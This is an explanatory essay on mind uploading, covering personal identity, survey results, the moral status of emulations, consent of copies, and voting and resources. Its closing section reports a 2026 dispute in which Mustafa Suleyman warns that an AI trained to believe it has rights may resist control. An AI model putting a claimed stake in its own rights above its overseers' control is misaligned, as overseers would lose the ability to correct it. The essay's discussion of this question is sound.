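In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson describes a related difficulty. Suppose two societies of admirers have a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death. The British society wants to question a replica, because it thinks the real man has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants the real man back, to attract visitors. But both would have to load the same scan in the same way. If uploading moves people into computers, there is no difference between resurrecting Wittgenstein and making a replica of him.

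### Bodies and patterns

Olson thinks uploading can't move anyone, because people are material things, most likely living organisms. To move a material thing, you have to move at least some of its matter, so you can't send a dog by telegraph. A body does replace nearly all its atoms over the years, but never all at once. Uploading sends only information, so the organism stays behind, alive or dead.

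This easily explains why the copy isn't Nadia. It fits less well with what many people would say if surgeons moved her brain into another body: that she went with it and left most of the organism behind. Olson notes that some philosophers identify people with their brains, but a brain can't be sent as information either.

Kurzweil suggests instead that a person is a pattern, like the one water makes rushing past rocks. The same pattern could exist first in a brain and then in a computer. Olson replies that a person can't be a pattern, because patterns can't change or do anything. If people rearrange a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs have a different pattern, but the square pattern hasn't changed. Nadia does change, for example when she falls asleep. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person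 could have many instances, as a book can have many copies.

According to The New Atlantis, the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, who supports human enhancement, complains that people who hope to upload themselves claim to be materialists but treat the mind as separate from the body. Pigliucci objects that simulated thought is like simulated photosynthesis, which makes no sugar. Like the simulated rain example, this objection bears more on whether the copy would be conscious than on whether it would be Nadia.

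### Memories and branches

According to the psychological view, Nadia survives if someone later has memories, beliefs and a character that come from hers in the right way. A faithful emulation would qualify, but so would a second one. If the clinic starts one copy in Oslo and another in Lima, they can't both be Nadia, because one may be asleep while the other is awake.

Some defenders of this view therefore say that Nadia survives only if she has a single successor. Others say she is whichever successor is most closely related to her, which is the woman in the kitchen after a non-destructive scan and the copy after a destructive one. If they are right, Chalmers's second premise is false.

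Both rules make survival depend on events elsewhere. Under the single-successor rule, the copy in Oslo is Nadia if the computer in Lima fails to start, but someone else if it starts. Olson points out that, if this were right, Martians could end his life mid-sentence by secretly copying his brain, and nobody would notice, including the new person who finished the sentence.

Michael Cerullo argues that Nadia would continue as both copies. Surgeons sometimes remove one half of a patient's brain, and the patient survives. Cerullo reasons that if either half would be enough on its own, both should carry on the patient's consciousness when both survive. On this view, Nadia's consciousness continues in anything that has at least half of her psychological structure, so her survival doesn't depend on distant events. But two people who live separate lives are not one person, so Cerullo has to give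 up the idea that survival means remaining one and the same individual.

Another way to allow branching is to treat a person as something that extends through time, like a railway line. Two lines can share a track and then separate. On this view, two people shared Nadia's life up to the scan, and each survives as a different copy.

### Parfit's answer

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped this debate, thought that identity is not what matters in survival. If someone's brain is split in two, he argued, neither of the two resulting people is identical to the original. But each has the memories, intentions and character that give us reason to care about our own future, so having two such successors instead of one is not as bad as death. If he is right, Nadia could get what she wants from survival by uploading, even if no copy is strictly her.

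Olson uses a thought experiment to test whether a copy would have everything that matters in survival. Kidnappers will scan him without harming him, start a copy, and then torture either the copy or the man with his body, whichever he chooses. If the copy had everything that matters, a completely selfish person would be indifferent, but Olson would much rather they tortured the copy.

Most people would probably agree with Olson, which is some evidence against Parfit. But the copy would remember making the choice and would bitterly regret it. Our instincts about pain also come from a world in which everyone has only one future body. Olson admits he may be wrong about what is in his own interest.

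### Replacing the brain gradually

Chalmers also gives an argument for survival. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Nadia's brain with working silicon each month for 100 months. She keeps working and visiting her mother throughout. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills her, and if none does, she survives them all.

The surgeons could then do the same thing over a few hours or a few seconds. If she survives that, Chalmers asks, why wouldn't she survive destructive uploading, which replaces her whole brain at once?

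A critic can reply that the intermediate stages matter. Most people would say that a ship whose planks are replaced one by one is still the same ship, even if the work takes only a few days, but that a duplicate built from new planks is another ship. Gradual replacement also keeps some of the old matter in place at each step, which Olson says a material thing needs to persist. But if Nadia is an organism, she still dies at some point during the replacement, because the silicon isn't alive.

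Chalmers is fairly confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans toward thinking they would also survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to try it. This is a practical problem because whole-brain scans are destructive, and nobody has the device that gradual uploading would need to take over a living neuron's work.

### What philosophers think

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 1,000 philosophers answered a question on whether a person survives when a digital emulation replaces the brain.

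| Case | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digital emulation replaces the brain | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| A teletransporter rebuilds the person from new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

A teletransporter destroys the body and builds an exact living duplicate elsewhere, so it raises the same problem of identity as uploading, without the doubt about whether a computer can be conscious. That doubt may explain why more philosophers expect uploading to be fatal than expect teletransportation to be. The uploading question didn't distinguish gradual replacement from a sudden scan, and the answers might have been more favorable if it had.

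More philosophers favored the psychological view of identity (44%) than the biological view (19%), yet most thought uploading means death. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, 67% of those who held the psychological view thought people would survive a teletransporter, compared with 12% of those who held the biological view.

### Why the copy could matter anyway

A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake, so that one can wrong it. A copy could have moral status even if the scan killed Nadia. It would then be a new person who falsely remembers having had a childhood, but being new would no more excuse hurting the copy than it excuses hurting a newborn baby.

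In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom consider two principles against discrimination. Under these principles, two beings that work in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Seth could accept both principles and still deny that an emulation has the status of a person, because he doubts that it would have the same experience, or any at all.

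*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively holds that a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious and that uploading can be a form of survival, like waking from a coma. The copy's moral status depends only on the claim about consciousness, so philosophers don't have to agree about identity to settle it.

### Assuming the most

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes that when nobody knows whether an emulation can suffer, researchers should assume that it could have all the mental properties of the original and treat it accordingly. As BioEdge explains, mistreating an emulated laboratory animal would then be as wrong as mistreating a real one.

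Researchers will probably emulate animals before people, so animals matter most here. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg suggested giving virtual mice virtual painkillers and a good quality of life, and adds that their virtual surroundings might be too boring. Under the rule, an emulated fly would also deserve no more care than a real one. In the PhilPapers survey, about a third of philosophers thought some flies are conscious and about a quarter thought some worms are, so even the simplest emulations may deserve some caution.

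If emulations feel nothing, the rule could cause needless suffering. For example, it could make approval so slow that a laboratory uses 100 live mice instead of an emulated one. But researchers can easily repeat a simulation. If the laboratory ran the emulation 10,000 times and there was a 5% chance that it could suffer, the expected number of suffering mice would be 500. Virtual painkillers would avoid much of this dilemma, except in studies of pain itself.

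Partial emulations are harder to judge. A model of the visual system alone presumably can't suffer, since that part of a brain probably couldn't suffer by itself. A model that includes the circuits for pain and fear is more worrying, even if it can't move or make a sound.

Before a team gets a human emulation right, it may start dozens that are confused, terrified or in constant pain, and unable to say so. Under Sandberg's rule, the team would treat each one as it would a patient who can't consent. Nadia might agree to that risk in advance, but if Olson is right that she would not survive as the emulation, she would be agreeing on behalf of someone else.

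If something goes wrong, the team should usually pause the emulation and keep the file. On a functionalist view, a paused emulation feels nothing, and the team might be able to repair it later. The main harm of pausing would be that the emulation wakes up years later to find that friends have grown old or died. Deleting the only file would take away the emulation's future.

Sandberg first thought about this when he switched off his office computer one evening and realized he was deleting a neural network. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he decided that the network was simpler than the bacteria he was squashing as he walked, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about.

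### One thousand copies for one day

Cision's *Can software suffer?* lists a harder question from Sandberg's paper, about "killing" one version of an emulation while others keep running. Suppose Nadia agrees to a non-destructive scan. A company starts 1,000 copies, and each spends eight hours searching a different hospital's records for illnesses that doctors have missed. The company then deletes all the copies and pays Nadia.

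If the copies have no moral status, the company has only closed some programs, and the only consent it needed was Nadia's, to use her memories. If they do have moral status, the answer depends on which theory of survival is correct.

| Theory | Who agreed to the work? | What does deletion end? | Who owns Nadia's savings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological view, or closest successor | Only Nadia | 1,000 short lives | Nadia |
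| Branching identity | All of them, before they separated | 1,000 branches of a life that goes on in another | All 1,001 have a claim |
| Parfit's view | Nadia, though each copy remembers agreeing | Mainly one day's experience per copy | The theory doesn't say |

On the biological view, the company has killed 1,000 people who never agreed to anything. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that the copies have moral status should still see a 10% chance of 1,000 killings.

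On Parfit's view, deleting the copy after one day is closer to the forgotten party in Hanson's scenario, because nearly everything the copy cared about continues in Nadia. But this becomes less true with time. After ten years, the copy might have its own friends and a different view of Nadia's mother, and deleting it would be much more like killing an ordinary person.

Nadia's signature may not be enough under any of these theories. Suppose that at four o'clock one of the copies says it has changed its mind and wants to go on living. A volunteer in a drug trial can withdraw halfway through, even though the same person signed the consent form. The copy should have at least the same right to withdraw.

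Requiring every copy to consent would not solve the problem either. As with Hanson's lawyers, a few willing people would be enough, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that copies of these people could become an enormous exploited class. They also say we should try not to create minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created.

The company could save the copies instead of deleting them, and run them again when computing is cheaper. If storing each brain's synapses takes two petabytes, 1,000 copies would take 2,000, although storing one full scan and the changes in each copy might be enough. Bostrom and Shulman suggest something similar for early AI systems, so that people can later compensate them for restrictions that safety requires now.

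It is also hard to decide who owns what. Chalmers thinks it natural that the original would keep their possessions and friends, and that the copy would have some rights, but not to these. That seems fair if the copy lasts a day, but it is harsh if the copy lasts for decades, since it remembers earning the money. If there are several copies and one finds a new way to detect a rare disease, its discovery also draws on training they all share. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or a reputation.

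### Votes and crowding

Destructive uploading leaves the number of voters unchanged, but copying increases it and can change the result of an election. If each of Nadia's 1,000 copies could vote, she could outvote a village by renting computers for a day. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes copies might have to share their vote with them, so that Nadia and her copies would each have 1/1,001 of a vote. They think we would accept such a rule if ordinary people could duplicate themselves, so it need not discriminate against digital minds. It would still be hard on a copy that lived independently for thirty years and had no say in how many others Nadia made.

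Public money raises the same problem. Suppose a city spends $1 billion a year on a basic income for 50,000 people, or $20,000 each. If 950,000 copies also qualify, everyone gets $1,000 a year. That might support an emulation if computing were cheap, but a person couldn't live on it. Running an emulation today would cost an estimated $40,000 an hour, which is too expensive for copies to multiply this way, so there would be time to make rules first.

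Shulman and Bostrom also describe *super-beneficiaries*, digital minds that gain far more well-being from the same resources than any human could. A simple utilitarian theory would then require people to give them everything. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that their paper seems to confuse two ways digital minds could outweigh people, by each benefiting more or by being more numerous. The difference matters for policy because limits on copying address only the second. They would help with a million copies of Nadia, who would outweigh her neighbors mainly by their number, but would do much less about a single mind with enormous needs.

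Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which humans get 0.01% of all resources and super-beneficiaries get the rest. If digital minds made the world a million times richer, the human share would be 100 times everything people have now. They admit that the hard part is ensuring that the majority keeps the agreement. One way would be to design digital minds that want to keep it. For an upload, that would mean altering a particular person's values, which most people would find much harder to justify than teaching a child to respect the law.

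Emulations would also need protection from whoever runs them, who could imprison or torture them without anyone outside knowing. Bostrom and Shulman think society would have to monitor private computers. They imagine a digital inspector that checks a computer, reports only whether it found a crime, and forgets everything else. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, also relies more on institutions than on individual ethics to protect emulations, but favors competing institutions over one central authority. Competition would help only if emulations could leave a bad host, and a host that holds the only copy of an emulation's file can stop it from leaving.

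### The 2026 dispute over AI welfare

AI companies are already debating whether their own models could have moral status. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses in training its model Claude. In it, Anthropic says it is not sure whether Claude has moral status but takes the possibility seriously enough to be cautious.

In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (September 2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, replied that AIs are not conscious and that developers must not train them to act as if they were. He thinks an AI that believes it has rights may be impossible to control. According to Business Today's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic’s AI consciousness training could have ‘disastrous’ impact*, he also accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning, because it trains Claude on ideas about consciousness and Claude then produces language that reflects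 them.

Even if he is right about that language, that wouldn't show that Claude has no feelings, and he accepts that the science of consciousness is unsettled. The worry about control is separate and could be correct even if AIs were conscious. Mint's *'Will have disastrous impact on humanity'* reports that he wants companies to keep speculation about a model's inner life out of its training and publish it separately for public review.

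The case for moral status is stronger for an emulation than for a language model. The charge of circularity wouldn't apply to Nadia's copy, as long as its complaints of pain came from the copied brain and not from training on her words. Suleyman also points out that language models lack the biological mechanisms of survival and bodily regulation. An emulation with a simulated body would have simulated versions of them, though that wouldn't satisfy Seth. Under Sandberg's rule, researchers should treat an emulation like its original. The rule doesn't cover language models, because they aren't copies of particular minds.

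Suleyman's worry about control, however, applies even more strongly to an upload. Nadia already believes she has rights, so a faithful copy would believe it too. Its makers could remove that belief only by altering the copy's mind without its consent, or by making a less faithful copy.
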